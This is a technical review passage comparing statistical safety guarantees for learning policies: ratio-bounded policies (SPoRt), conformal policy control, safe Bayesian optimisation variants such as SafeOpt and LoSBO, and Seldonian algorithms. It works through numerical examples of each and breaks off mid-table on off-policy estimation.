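Cloete and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy trained under projection having learned to improve the robot's actual behaviour, whereas the pre-trained policy never had to take the projection into account. This is plausible, but the training differed in other ways too. For the policy trained under projection, touching the hazard ended the episode, so the robot lost its chance of reaching the goal. In pre-training the episode continued, so there was no penalty for driving through the hazard.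 The two policies also came from different learning algorithms. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the safety at ρ = 100 came from the projection and how much from the penalty of ending the episode.

The evidence that the robot is safe at ρ = 100 comes entirely from testing it afterwards. In a talk about the work, Cloete and colleagues suggest using ρ as a setting for risk aversion until someone finds a less conservative bound. This may well be useful in practice, but it gives up having a bound known in advance, which was the reason for limiting the ratio.

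Below about ρ = 1.05, the prior bound is tighter because it is based on a longer test. The range of ρ over which it stays tighter depends on the confidence level, which Cloete and colleagues give only for the base policy. They probably used δ = 10⁻⁷ for the posterior bound as well, because a bound of 0.025 would then correspond to three or four violations in 1,000 episodes, which fits the base policy's rate of about 0.45%. At 95% confidence, the same bound would correspond to 16 or 17 violations, far too many at ρ = 1, where the policy under test is the base policy.

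On that reading, recomputing everything at 95% lowers the posterior bound to between 0.008 and 0.009, about a third of the published value. The prior bound starts at 0.0058 and exceeds the posterior bound from a point between ρ = 1.01 and 1.02. It still reaches 1 at about ρ = 1.28, barely later than before, because the exponent matters much more than the starting value. The extreme confidence level therefore accounts for much of the range in which the prior bound is better, because a test of 1,000 episodes can't show very much at that level.

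Training under projection took 30,000 steps, or a little over 2,000 episodes. With a prior bound of 0.1, the guarantee allows more than 200 violations. At the base policy's observed rate, the robot would have had about ten, and the chance of having none would have been less than 1 in 10,000. Cloete and colleagues don't report how many violations occurred.

Violations also occurred before this stage. The base policy had several while it was learning, which Cloete and colleagues consider acceptable because that phase could take place in a simulator or with a safety harness. Testing the base policy that way would be harder, because the theorem holds only if the physics is the same in the test and in later use. The test produced about 45 violations, counting missed time limits, which is probably more than occurred during the training it was supposed to make safe.

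### Why the bound grows so quickly

Cloete and colleagues blame what they call "artificial probability mass". The bound treats every action, including the dangerous ones, as if it had become ρ times as likely, although the real probabilities must add up to 1. At ρ = 1.25, the bound's probabilities add up to 1.25 after one step and 108 after 21.

The bound can be exact even when the policy changes, contrary to their conclusion. Suppose the robot touches the hazard only if it turns left at every one of 21 steps, and the base policy turns left with probability 0.8 each time. It then touches the hazard in 0.8²¹, or about 0.9%, of episodes. A new policy that always turns left has a ratio of 1.25 at each step and touches the hazard in every episode, which is exactly the rate the bound allows. So no one can tighten the bound using only ε_base, ρ and $T$.

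If contact depends on a single turn, however, the same ratio can raise the risk only from 0.9% to about 1.1%. The test results suggest that the simulated robot is much closer to this case. But the bound uses only the number of violations in the base policy's record, not which actions led to them.

### Reweighting the record

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use that missing information. Their setting is simpler than the robot's. A system receives a context, such as a molecule to improve, and takes a single action, such as proposing a new one. It then incurs a loss, for instance 1 if the new molecule cannot be made and 0 otherwise. The system has a safe policy with recorded outcomes and an untried optimised policy.

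Suppose the safe policy proposes a standard design 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and the optimised policy proposes bold designs 80% of the time. Prinster and colleagues cap the optimised policy's probabilities at ρ times the safe policy's, and then rescale them so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_{\rho}(a\mid x)\propto\min\big(\pi_{\text{opt}}(a\mid x),\ \rho\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid x)\big).$$

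With ρ = 2, the cap reduces the share of bold designs from 0.8 to 0.2. The share of standard designs is already 0.2, so after rescaling the policy proposes each kind half the time. Bold designs are then five times as common as under the safe policy, even though ρ is 2. In this method, raising ρ moves the system gradually from the safe policy to the optimised one, but ρ doesn't strictly limit the ratio as it does in SPoRt.

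The safe policy's record can be used to estimate the new policy's risk. If 1% of standard designs and 20% of bold designs fail, the safe policy's risk is 2.9%. To match the new policy's even split, each recorded bold design gets a weight of 5 and each standard design a weight of 5/9. The weighted failure rate is 10.5%, which is the new policy's true risk. Multiplying the safe policy's risk by the largest ratio, as SPoRt does, would give 14.5%. The gap is small here because there is only one action.

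For molecules or texts, the number of possible actions is so large that no program can compute the rescaling. *Rejection sampling* avoids this by drawing an action from the optimised policy and accepting it with probability $\min(1,\rho\,\pi_{\text{safe}}/\pi_{\text{opt}})$. In the example, it accepts every standard design and a quarter of the bold ones, which produces the even split and takes 2.5 draws per accepted design on average. The system never carries out a rejected action. When ρ is small, drawing from the safe policy and applying a similar rule takes fewer draws. Neither version requires retraining, so a user can apply different risk limits to the same pair of policies.

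### Choosing how far to go

Risk estimates are noisy, so trying many values of ρ and choosing the largest one that looks safe favours values whose estimates happen to be too low.

*Conformal risk control*, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, solves this problem in a simpler setting. The user sets a threshold, and making it more cautious never increases any loss. The user takes the losses from $n$ past cases, adds an imaginary case with the worst possible loss $B$, and picks the least cautious threshold that keeps the average within a target $r$. If the next case comes from the same source as the past ones, it is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ cases, so a threshold chosen knowing all $n+1$ losses would meet the target on average. Using $B$ in place of the unknown loss makes the threshold at least as cautious, so it also meets the target on average.

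The resulting guarantee limits the loss averaged over all the data sets that the user might have collected. Such a guarantee needs less evidence than one that holds with high probability. With 999 past cases and a target of 1%, the conformal rule accepts a threshold that led to nine failures, whereas a Clopper-Pearson limit at 95% confidence allows only four. However, the average can meet the target even if some data sets lead to a much riskier policy. If nine data sets in ten led to a policy with a 5% risk and the tenth led to one with a 55% risk, the average would meet a target of 10%, and a user with the tenth data set would get no warning.

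In policy control, raising ρ may increase or reduce the risk, so a smaller ρ can't be assumed to be at least as safe as a larger one. Prinster and colleagues therefore start with a very small ρ, which reproduces the safe policy, and raise it gradually until the risk estimate exceeds the target. They keep the last value that passed, so every smaller value they tried has also passed. The estimate again includes an imaginary case with the worst loss, and gives it the largest weight that any new action could have. With 1,000 recorded designs, this would raise the 10.5% in the example to 10.9%.

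Their theorem bounds the average loss of the chosen policy by

$$r+\max(r,\,B-r)\,s,$$

where $s$ measures how much the chosen ρ changes, on average and in relative terms, when one recorded case replaces another. If the worst loss is 1, the target is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.05, the bound is 0.24, not far above the target. With a target of 0.01 and the same $s$, it is about 0.06, six times what the user asked for. For rare failures, the theorem is useful only if the choice of ρ hardly depends on any single case, but when failures are rare, a single recorded failure can matter a great deal.

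The theorem also assumes exact weights. Because later policies depend on the outcomes of earlier ones, computing these weights requires considering every order in which the data could have arrived, which no program can do for realistic amounts of data. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from a sample. Their proof doesn't cover these approximations, so experiments are needed to test how the method performs with them.

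### Requested and realised risk

One experiment involves no change of policy and tests only Prinster and colleagues' extension of conformal risk control to losses that can rise as the threshold becomes more cautious. A language model had answered medical questions, and a second model had split the answers into individual claims. The method then removed claims whose confidence score fell below a threshold. The loss was the share of false claims among those that remained. Averaged over 25 random divisions of the data, this share was at or below every target level tested. The method also kept at least as many true claims as its competitors, and often many more. Prinster and colleagues attribute one competitor's greater caution to its stronger guarantee, which holds with high probability.

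The second experiment tests policy control itself. A program chose which records to learn from next in three data sets covering robot arm movements, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. It favored records whose predictions were most uncertain, and the researchers defined the constraint so that these were usually forbidden. The method kept to the requested violation rate of 0.2 while the program's predictions improved. In some cases the predictions were better than those of an unconstrained program.

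In the third, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80%, while the method held it to the requested level. Moderate control, with targets above 0.6, produced the best sequences, probably because the model used fewer trials on infeasible ones.

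The realised risk in these experiments was therefore close to the requested risk, whereas SPoRt's prior and posterior bounds differed fortyfold at ρ = 1.25. But the two policy-control experiments involved much higher risks. A target of 0.2 is more than twenty times SPoRt's 0.009, and a target of 0.6 makes sense only where a violation does no more than waste a trial. When failures are this common, even a modest record contains many of them, so the estimates are more stable. Success at these risk levels is weak evidence that the method would work for a robot that may touch a hazard only once in a thousand episodes.

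Prinster and colleagues did not test their method on long episodes, but someone could treat the robot's whole episode as one action. Its weight would be the product of up to 21 ratios, which is at most 108 if no ratio exceeds 1.25. With 10,000 recorded episodes, one imaginary violation of that weight would add about 1.1 percentage points to the risk estimate, whereas SPoRt multiplies the base policy's entire bound by 108. But the guarantee would hold only on average, and the estimate would be based on about 45 violations, some of which might be counted many times over.

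Reweighting can't help with actions that the base policy never takes, because they don't appear in its record, and SPoRt's ratio rules them out. If the cautious robot never turns sharply, neither method can justify a sharp turn, however many episodes the robot records. Cloete and colleagues describe their method as best suited to improving something a system can already do.

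## Exploring only where a model's confidence band says it is safe

A learner needs some reason to expect that untried behaviour will resemble tested behaviour before it tries a turn that the base policy never makes. *Safe Bayesian optimisation* relies on smoothness, so if the robot cleared the hazard by a wide margin at one steering angle, it will probably clear it at a slightly sharper angle.

Suppose the robot's policy has a single adjustable setting $x$, the angle at which it turns around the hazard. Let $f(x)$ be the robot's clearance in centimetres, which must stay at or above a threshold $h$. Nobody knows $f$, but a trial at setting $x$ gives a noisy measurement of $f(x)$. The learner starts with at least one safe setting, much as SPoRt starts with a base policy.

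Bayesian optimisation looks for the best setting in as few trials as possible. It fits a model to the results so far and uses the model to pick the next trial. Sui and colleagues added the safety constraint in 2015 with the SafeOpt algorithm. Engineers have since used SafeOpt and its variants to tune quadrotor controllers and deep brain stimulation. In the original version, $f$ is the quantity both to maximise and to keep above the threshold. Later versions give the constraint its own function. The robot would need one of these, because its goal is speed and its constraint is clearance.

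A violation here is a trial at a setting where $f(x)$ is below $h$. Because $f$ is the value without noise, the guarantee doesn't cover random variation between episodes at the same setting. If the clearance itself varies between episodes, a setting with a safe average could still lead to occasional contact.

### How SafeOpt picks the next trial

SafeOpt's model is a *Gaussian process*. Its main ingredient is a *kernel* $k(x,x')$, which gives the similarity of any two settings. The similarity is usually 1 for identical settings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by a *length scale*. After $t$ trials the model gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for every setting:

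$$\mu_t(x)=k_t(x)^{\top}(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}y_t,\qquad \sigma_t^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_t(x)^{\top}(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}k_t(x).$$

Here $y_t$ lists the measurements, $k_t(x)$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the settings already tried, $K_t$ contains the similarities among those settings, and λ is the assumed noise variance. The standard deviation is small near settings the robot has tried and grows with distance from them. The measurements $y_t$ appear only in the first formula, so a surprising result shifts the prediction but doesn't increase the standard deviation unless someone refits the kernel.

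SafeOpt surrounds the prediction with a band from $\mu_t(x)-b\,\sigma_t(x)$ to $\mu_t(x)+b\,\sigma_t(x)$, where $b$ is the *scaling factor*. It may try a setting only if the lower limit of the band is above the threshold. For a predicted clearance of 30 cm with a standard deviation of 4 cm, the lower limit is 22 cm at $b=2$ and −10 cm at $b=10$. If the threshold is 10 cm, the robot may try this setting at $b=2$ but not at $b=10$.

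The original algorithm also uses a limit $L$ on how steeply $f$ can change. A setting near a safe one is also safe if $f$, starting from the lower limit at the safe setting, cannot fall below $h$ over the distance between them. SafeOpt considers the safe settings that could be the best and those whose results could show that more settings are safe, then tries the one with the widest band.

If the band contains $f$ at every setting and after every trial, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting. A band that is right 95% of the time at any one setting would not be enough. After each trial, SafeOpt checks all the settings on a grid and admits every one whose lower limit clears the threshold. The settings it admits wrongly are those where the prediction happens to be much too high, so checking more settings gives more chances for an error. Each new trial also gives another chance, just as it does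 for a tester who recomputes a limit after every episode. SafeOpt therefore needs

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le b_t\,\sigma_t(x)\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and all } t\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

This makes the probability of a run without safety violations at least 1−δ. The probability is over the noise alone, and $f$ is fixed, so the guarantee has to hold for the particular function the user faces.

### The formula for the scaling factor

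Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a formula that follows from a 2012 thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

$$b_t = B+\frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\Big(I+\frac{K_t}{\lambda}\Big)+2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

$R$ describes the size of the noise. The determinant measures how much the model has learned from the trials. It rises as the robot tries new settings, so $b$ grows during the run. $B$ is an upper limit on the *norm* of $f$, written $\|f\|$, which measures how rough the function is relative to the kernel.

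The norm is easiest to understand for a function built from a finite number of kernel-shaped bumps, with heights $\alpha_i$ and centres $x_i$:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad \|f\|^2=\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

The norm limits how much the function can change between two settings. If $f$ changes by 1 between them, its norm must be at least 1 when their similarity is 0.5 and at least 7.1 when it is 0.99.

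$B$ stays in the formula even when measurements are perfect, because the function can still vary between the tried settings as much as its norm allows. Without noise, $\sigma_t(x)$ is exactly the largest possible error in the prediction at $x$ for a function of norm 1. For a function of norm 10, the error can be ten times as large, so the band must extend ten standard deviations on each side of the prediction.

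An error in $B$ matters much more than the choice of δ. If $R/\sqrt{\lambda}$ is 1 and the log determinant is 20, lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises $b$ by only 0.8. If the user sets $B$ to 2.5 when the true norm is 10, $b$ is too low by 7.5.

People have rarely used the formula. Older versions of it were hard to compute and often gave bands so wide that no exploration was possible. Programmers instead set $b$ to a constant, usually 2 and sometimes 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a proved value of $b$. Programs with a constant $b$ have worked well in many applications, but the theorem does not apply to them.

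### The same function with three scaling factors

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the band without running SafeOpt. They generated 100 random functions of norm 10 and drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements from each. With $b=2$, the function left the band at one or more points in 27% of data sets on average. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, close to the largest possible for that average, so the band must have failed nearly every time for some functions and hardly ever for others. They took measurements from only a quarter of the range over which they checked the band, so many of the failures may have been far from any data.

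They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function of norm 10, with fresh noise each time:

- With $b=2$, 2,862 runs contained a violation.
- With the proved formula, the true norm and δ = 0.01, no run did.
- With the same formula and δ but a norm of 2.5, 1,338 runs did.

With no violations in 10,000 runs, the formula for a clean test puts the failure rate below 0.03% at 95% confidence. The theorem allowed 1%, or about 100 runs with violations, so its guarantee was loose by a factor of more than thirty. When the norm was set too low, the theorem no longer applied, and the failure rate was 13%. The user would have seen the same promise of 99% safety in both cases, because the two versions differ only in the norm, which the user has to supply.

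These counts equal the worst results in the paper's summary of 100 functions, so this function was apparently the least favourable of them. The table compares the choices over all 100 functions, again with 10,000 runs for each. Final performance is 100% if SafeOpt ends at the function's maximum and 0% if it ends at the safety threshold.

| Choice of b | Runs that never started | Runs with violations, average | Runs with violations, worst function | Final performance |
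|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, b = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
| Formula, norm set to 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| Formula, true norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Formula, norm set to 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

With the norm set to 2.5, the average failure rate is 0.86%, below the guaranteed maximum of 1%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, and the failure rate for the worst one is far above 1%. Someone who tested this version on many functions and looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the guarantee was sound.

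With the true norm, SafeOpt had no violations in a million runs, which puts its average failure rate for these functions below 3 in a million. It was safe partly because it did not explore at all in 30% of the runs, presumably because the confidence band was too wide for any new setting to qualify as safe.

### Nobody knows the norm

Fiedler and colleagues use the name Real-β-SafeOpt for SafeOpt with the proved formula, because β is the usual symbol for the scaling factor. The algorithm needs a value for $B$ before the first trial, and the user can't find one by trial and error because every error would be a safety violation.

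In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) reviewed several mathematical expressions for the norm, looking for one that an engineer could use. For many kernels, the norm is a kind of energy in which rapid wiggles count most, which helps with intuition but doesn't give a number. Other expressions compute the norm from the function's values at a finite set of points, but those values must be exact, and the results generally approach the norm from below, whereas safety requires an upper bound. They conclude that engineers can't at present derive a reliable upper bound from what they usually know about a system.

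Entering a very high norm as a precaution doesn't work well either. In the table, entering twice the true norm kept two thirds of the runs from starting. It's also hard to say what norm would be very high for an unknown function.

The kernel has to be right as well. In another experiment, Fiedler and colleagues gave Real-β-SafeOpt the true norm but a length scale four times too long, which makes distant settings look more alike than they are. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. Both figures are far above the promised 1%, but they can't both be right, because the average rate can't exceed the rate for the worst function.

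### Relying on a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues' own repair is to take the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs two limits from the user: $L$, the steepest slope that $f$ can have, and $E$, the largest possible measurement error. After measuring $y_t$ at setting $x_t$, it adds every setting $x$ to the safe set for which

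$$y_t-E-L\,|x-x_t|\ge h.$$

The error is at most $E$, so the true value at $x_t$ is at least $y_t-E$. Between $x_t$ and $x$ the function can fall by at most $L|x-x_t|$, so $f(x)$ is at least the left-hand side, which is at least $h$. The starting settings are safe by assumption, so every setting LoSBO tries is safe.

Suppose the robot measures a clearance of 30 cm, the measurement is accurate to within 2 cm, the clearance changes by at most 5 cm per degree of steering, and the threshold is 10 cm. The robot may then turn up to 3.6 degrees more sharply. This is a hard guarantee, with no δ, as long as the 2 cm and 5 cm limits are correct.

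LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which of the safe settings to try. A bad kernel or a low $b$ can make the search inefficient but not unsafe, so users can tune both freely. With $b=2$, LoSBO had no violations on the same 100 functions. Only 0.018% of runs never started, and final performance was 90.9%, better than every version of SafeOpt in the table.

The researchers calculated the slope limit from the function itself and added 10%, so the absence of violations only confirms that the program behaves as proved. A user with an unknown function can't calculate the limit this way. The experiments with wrong assumptions kept the slope limit correct and changed the kernel and its length scale, which don't affect LoSBO's safety. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best setting it can safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could get stuck on some unusual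 functions, although they never saw this happen.

LoSBO's advantage depends on whether a slope limit is easier to justify than a norm. Fiedler and colleagues argue that it is, because engineers know what a slope means and can sometimes derive a limit from physics or detailed simulations. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object that both of LoSBO's limits are unknown in practice and that estimating a slope limit is about as hard as estimating a norm.

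Their example for the norm applies equally to the slope. In it, a system's distance from its resting point is multiplied by $a$ at every step. Starting from a distance of 1, after 100,000 steps the distance is about 0.00005 if $a$ is 0.9999 and about 22,000 if $a$ is 1.0001. A slope limit high enough to cover this jump would leave LoSBO hardly able to explore, and a lower one would be false at the edge of stability, where the limit is most needed. Still, an engineer can at least discuss whether a clearance could change by more than 5 cm per degree, which no one can do for a norm of 10.

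LoSBO and SafeOpt both check a grid of settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three adjustable quantities. Fiedler and colleagues also offer LoS-GP-UCB, which keeps the same guarantee without a grid. It did only slightly worse than LoSBO on simple functions, and they ran it with up to ten adjustable quantities.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep SafeOpt's band but estimate the norm during the run. The norm of the model's own prediction, the obvious estimate, is usually too low because the smooth curve through the measurements leaves out any roughness between them.

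*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) starts from a neural network's guess at the norm of the unknown function. The guess must be at least the average norm of thousands of random functions that agree with the measurements and otherwise vary freely, plus a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. In an illustration with a true norm of 1, this minimum fell from 5.71 after 5 measurements to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The paper's theorem assumes that the true norm is no higher than the average norm of all such random functions. It covers only the norm estimate, not the safety of the whole run.

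One experiment compared PACSBO with SafeOpt on a function of norm 2. When SafeOpt assumed a norm of 0.4, it tried unsafe settings. PACSBO started just as optimistically, with random functions that were much too smooth, but stayed safe. However, the theorem's assumption had probably failed in this case, and the neural network's estimate, which has no guarantee, happened to be high enough.

The 2025 method replaces the average with a ranking. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements, sorts them by norm, discards those with the highest norms and uses the highest remaining norm as its estimate. The scenario approach determines how many to discard, using the same binomial sum as the Clopper-Pearson limit. Tokmak and colleagues wanted 99% confidence that the estimate is high enough with a probability of at least 90%, which allows them to discard about 78 of the 1,000.

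The safety theorem then guarantees a run without violations with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, again with 99% confidence. Up to about one run in nine could therefore contain a violation. This guarantee is much weaker than SafeOpt's 99%, which applies when the user knows the norm.

It also isn't clear that the proof establishes with 90% confidence that the estimate is high enough throughout the run. The 90% applies to each estimate separately, and the method always keeps the lowest estimate so far, so one estimate that is too low makes the kept value too low from then on.

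The theorem's main assumption is that the unknown function's norm is drawn from the same source as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the function, since there is only one fixed function and nobody can sample from the source it came from. SafeOpt's 99% guarantee applies to every function within the norm limit, but this theorem's 89% is partly an average over functions. In Fiedler and colleagues' experiment with the norm set too low, the average failure rate over functions looked acceptable even though one function failed in 13% of runs.

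To test the norm estimate, Tokmak and colleagues generated 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10. The estimate was too low for two of them, or 1%, with an upper limit of about 3% at 95% confidence, well within the 10% allowed. However, these functions were also sums of randomly placed bumps with random heights, much like the ones the method generates for itself. The test therefore shows that the calculation works when the assumption roughly holds, but not that the clearance of a real robot resembles a random sum of bumps. Only the assumption rules out a narrow dip in $f$ between two tried settings, because the measurements would look the same with or without it.

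They expect the roughest behaviour in the unsafe region, which the learner never visits, so they also estimate separate norms for small neighbourhoods around the settings already tried. This allows narrower confidence bands where the function is smooth, and finer grids when there are many quantities to adjust.

In simulation, they trained a policy for each of six standard control tasks, including a lunar lander and a four-legged walker. They then changed the simulator, for example by adding wind, and adjusted up to eight quantities to correct the policy. Their method improved the reward in all six tasks without a violation. SafeOpt with a low norm often violated the constraint, for instance by crashing the lander, and with a high norm it mostly explored very little or stopped early.

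They also tuned a controller that balances a real pendulum upright, in one run of 30 iterations without a violation. The guarantee applies to whole runs, and one clean run shows only, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 95% of runs would fail. The experiment is good evidence that the method is practical on hardware, but it barely tests whether the 89% is right.

### Accepting a fixed share of violations

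*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) drops all assumptions about the shape of the function, but the user must accept some violations. The user chooses the number of trials $T$ and the maximum share of them that can have violations, say 10%, and the algorithm stays within that limit.

It does this by adjusting $b$. A running tally rises after each violation and falls a little after each safe trial, and a higher tally means a wider band. Once the tally reaches 1, $b$ becomes infinite, so no untried setting can clear the threshold and the learner has to return to a setting from its safe starting set. These safe trials lower the tally until exploration can resume.

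With 50 trials and a target of 30%, the learner may have up to 15 violations. The tally starts at 0. At the update rate that Zhang and colleagues use, a violation adds about 1.45 to the tally and a safe trial subtracts about 0.55. A violation on the first trial therefore sends the robot back to its safe setting for one trial. This lowers the tally to 0.90, and the next trial uses $b=1.6$. If that trial is safe, $b$ drops to about 0.45.

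The proof limits the number of violations by limiting the tally, which is a running count of violations beyond an internal target. Violations can happen only while the tally is below 1, so the tally can never rise above 1 by more than a single violation adds. The algorithm sets the internal target slightly below the user's to leave room for the last step.

The argument does not require the model to be accurate. Even if every excursion from the safe setting led to a violation, the algorithm would still meet its target by running enough trials at the safe setting to make up for them. The guarantee limits only the total number of violations, so the next trial may still be unsafe.

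The algorithm must detect each violation when it happens. If the measurements are noisy, it counts a trial as a violation whenever the measurement falls below the threshold plus a margin. The user must then supply a limit on how often large measurement errors occur, and the target holds with probability 1−δ instead of with certainty.

Zhang and colleagues tested SafeOpt and the conformal method 1,000 times each on an artificial problem without noise in the constraint. SafeOpt had no violations when it had the right kernel and an assumed norm at least as high as the true one, as its theorem guarantees. With a length scale three times too long, its violation rate was above 30% for much of a 50-trial run. The conformal method stayed below its 30% target throughout and reached 97.5% of the optimum, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt. With the wrong kernel and noisy measurements, SafeOpt became safer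 as the noise increased, because noise widens its confidence band.

The targets in these tests ranged from 10% to 30%, which may be acceptable for one of Zhang and colleagues' applications, recommending films that a user might dislike. Such rates would be harder to accept for a robot that could touch the hazard in one trial out of ten, and the target can't be made arbitrarily small. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for every target above zero, but the proof works only if the internal target is positive, which requires room for more than one violation in the run. With 20 trials and a target of 1%, a single violation on the first trial would already exceed the target, since one violation in 20 trials is 5%. A target of 1% needs more than 100 trials, and the guarantee then allows at least one violation.

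## Testing each new policy before it is used

Safe Bayesian optimisation restricts which settings the robot may try. Another approach lets the learner search freely, but every policy it proposes must pass a statistical test before the robot uses it. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) presents this as a general design for learning algorithms, called *Seldonian*. The design doesn't assume smoothness or limit how far a new policy may depart from the base policy, but it needs enough data for the test and often ends without a new policy.

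### Search on one part of the data, test on the other

A Seldonian algorithm starts with a data set $D$ and a measure $g(\theta)$ of the harm done by a policy $\theta$, where a value above zero counts as unsafe. For the robot, $g$ could be the probability of a violation minus 0.01, the permitted level. The user only needs to know how to recognise harm in a record, not the value of $g$ for any policy.

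The algorithm splits the data into two parts. It uses the first part to find the best policy it can, called the *candidate*, and the second part only to compute an upper confidence limit on the candidate's $g$. If the limit is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the user keeps the existing policy.

In their examples, Thomas and colleagues use 20% of the data to search for a policy and 80% to test it. During the search, the algorithm predicts the limit the test will produce and prefers candidates it expects to pass. One version doubles the margin in this prediction because the search favours policies that look better on the search data than they really are.

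The proof is short. The search never sees the test data, so the test treats the candidate as one fixed policy, and the limit falls below the candidate's true $g$ with probability at most δ. The algorithm can return an unsafe policy only when that happens. If $a(D)$ is whatever algorithm $a$ returns, and "no solution found" counts as safe, then

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The safety guarantee holds even if the search for new policies works badly. It also holds for an algorithm that never returns a new policy, so a record without unsafe policies means little unless we also know how often the algorithm returned a new policy.

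### What the guarantee limits

The formula limits the chance that a run ends with an unsafe policy, but not the share of unsafe policies among those the algorithm returns.

Suppose 1,000 teams each train a policy for the robot, with a permitted violation probability of 0.003 and a δ of 0.05. A candidate passes if it completes 1,000 simulated test episodes without a contact. The search works badly, so 900 teams have a candidate with a violation probability ε barely above 0.003, and only 100 have one with an ε of 0.001. Each unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing and each safe one a 37% chance, so about 45 unsafe and 37 safe policies pass. Only 4.5% of the teams receive an unsafe policy, which is within the 5% limit set by δ, but 55% of the returned policies are unsafe.

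The share of returned policies that are unsafe can't exceed δ divided by the probability that the algorithm returns a policy. Here that limit is 0.05/0.082, or 61%. The limit is close to δ if an algorithm returns a policy in nearly every run. It is much higher if the algorithm rarely returns one, so those policies deserve much less trust even with the same certificate.

How unsafe the candidates are also matters, because the policies that wrongly pass a test like this are mostly ones that barely exceed the limit. If the 900 bad candidates had an ε of 0.01, probably none would pass.

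### Weaker proofs that need less data

Hoeffding's inequality has such a wide margin that a test based on it rejects many safe candidates. Thomas and colleagues therefore also propose *quasi-Seldonian* algorithms, which compute the limit with Student's t-test or a bootstrap. A bootstrap draws many samples with replacement from the recorded data and uses the spread of their averages to set the limit. Both methods guarantee only approximately that the chance of returning an unsafe solution is at most δ.

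In one experiment, several programs predicted the university grades of 43,303 students from nine entrance exams. A program counted as unsafe if its average errors for men and women differed by more than 0.05 grade points. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two quasi-Seldonian programs that used the t-test each returned a formula that avoided this, with about 95% confidence.

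A version with Hoeffding's inequality would almost certainly have returned nothing. If half the students are women, the test data contain about 17,000 pairs of one man and one woman. If grades run from 0 to 4, the difference between the two errors in a pair can be anywhere from −8 to 8, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 0.17. This is more than three times the permitted difference, so the test would fail even if the observed difference were zero. With the t-test, the margin is about 0.02 even if individual errors have a standard deviation of a full grade point. Passing with Hoeffding's inequality would require nearly half a million students. Thomas and colleagues say that their Hoeffding version tends to need too much data to be practical.

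Another experiment in a detailed simulator of human metabolism is closer to the robot's problem. The policy sets the insulin dose before meals for a person with type 1 diabetes, and an episode is one day. A new policy counts as unsafe if it makes dangerously low blood sugar more common on average than the existing treatment does. A standard learning algorithm changed the treatment every time and often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm could improve the treatment with three to six months of data. In 200 trials it never returned a harmful policy, which puts its failure rate in this simulator below 1.5% at 95% confidence. Trials in which it kept the existing treatment count as safe.

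The t-test is much less reliable for rare violations, because its upper limit on the violation rate is zero when no violations occur in testing. If the permitted rate ε is 0.001, a candidate with a true rate of 0.002 completes 1,000 test episodes without a contact 13.5% of the time. The test therefore wrongly accepts this candidate 13.5% of the time, rather than at most the intended 5%. A bootstrap fails in the same way, because resampling a record with no violations can't produce any. The Clopper-Pearson limit would still be above 0.001 after 1,000 episodes without a contact, so an algorithm using it would correctly reject the candidate.

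### Testing a policy that nobody has run

One set of student records can test any formula for predicting grades, because the formula doesn't affect the exam results. But the robot's episodes depend on its policy, so to bound a candidate policy's risk before using it, the algorithm has to estimate that risk from episodes of the old policy. This is called *off-policy estimation*. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) combined it with a separate safety test.

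The usual method applies the reweighting described earlier to whole episodes. The weight $w_i$ of episode $i$ is the product of its action-probability ratios over all $T$ steps. If $c_i$ is 1 when the episode contains a contact and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ episodes is

$$\hat\varepsilon_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i c_i.$$

The estimate is right on average if the base policy has some chance of taking any action the new policy might take, but a few episodes can receive most of the total weight.

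If the new policy shifts the mean turning speed by $s$ base standard deviations at each of an episode's $T$ steps and changes nothing else, the average squared weight is $e^{Ts^2}$. Dividing the number of recorded episodes by this average gives roughly the number of episodes run with the new policy that would be as informative as the record.

| Shift of the mean, in base standard deviations | Average squared weight, 21 steps | What 10,000 recorded episodes are worth |
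|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.3 | about 4,300 |
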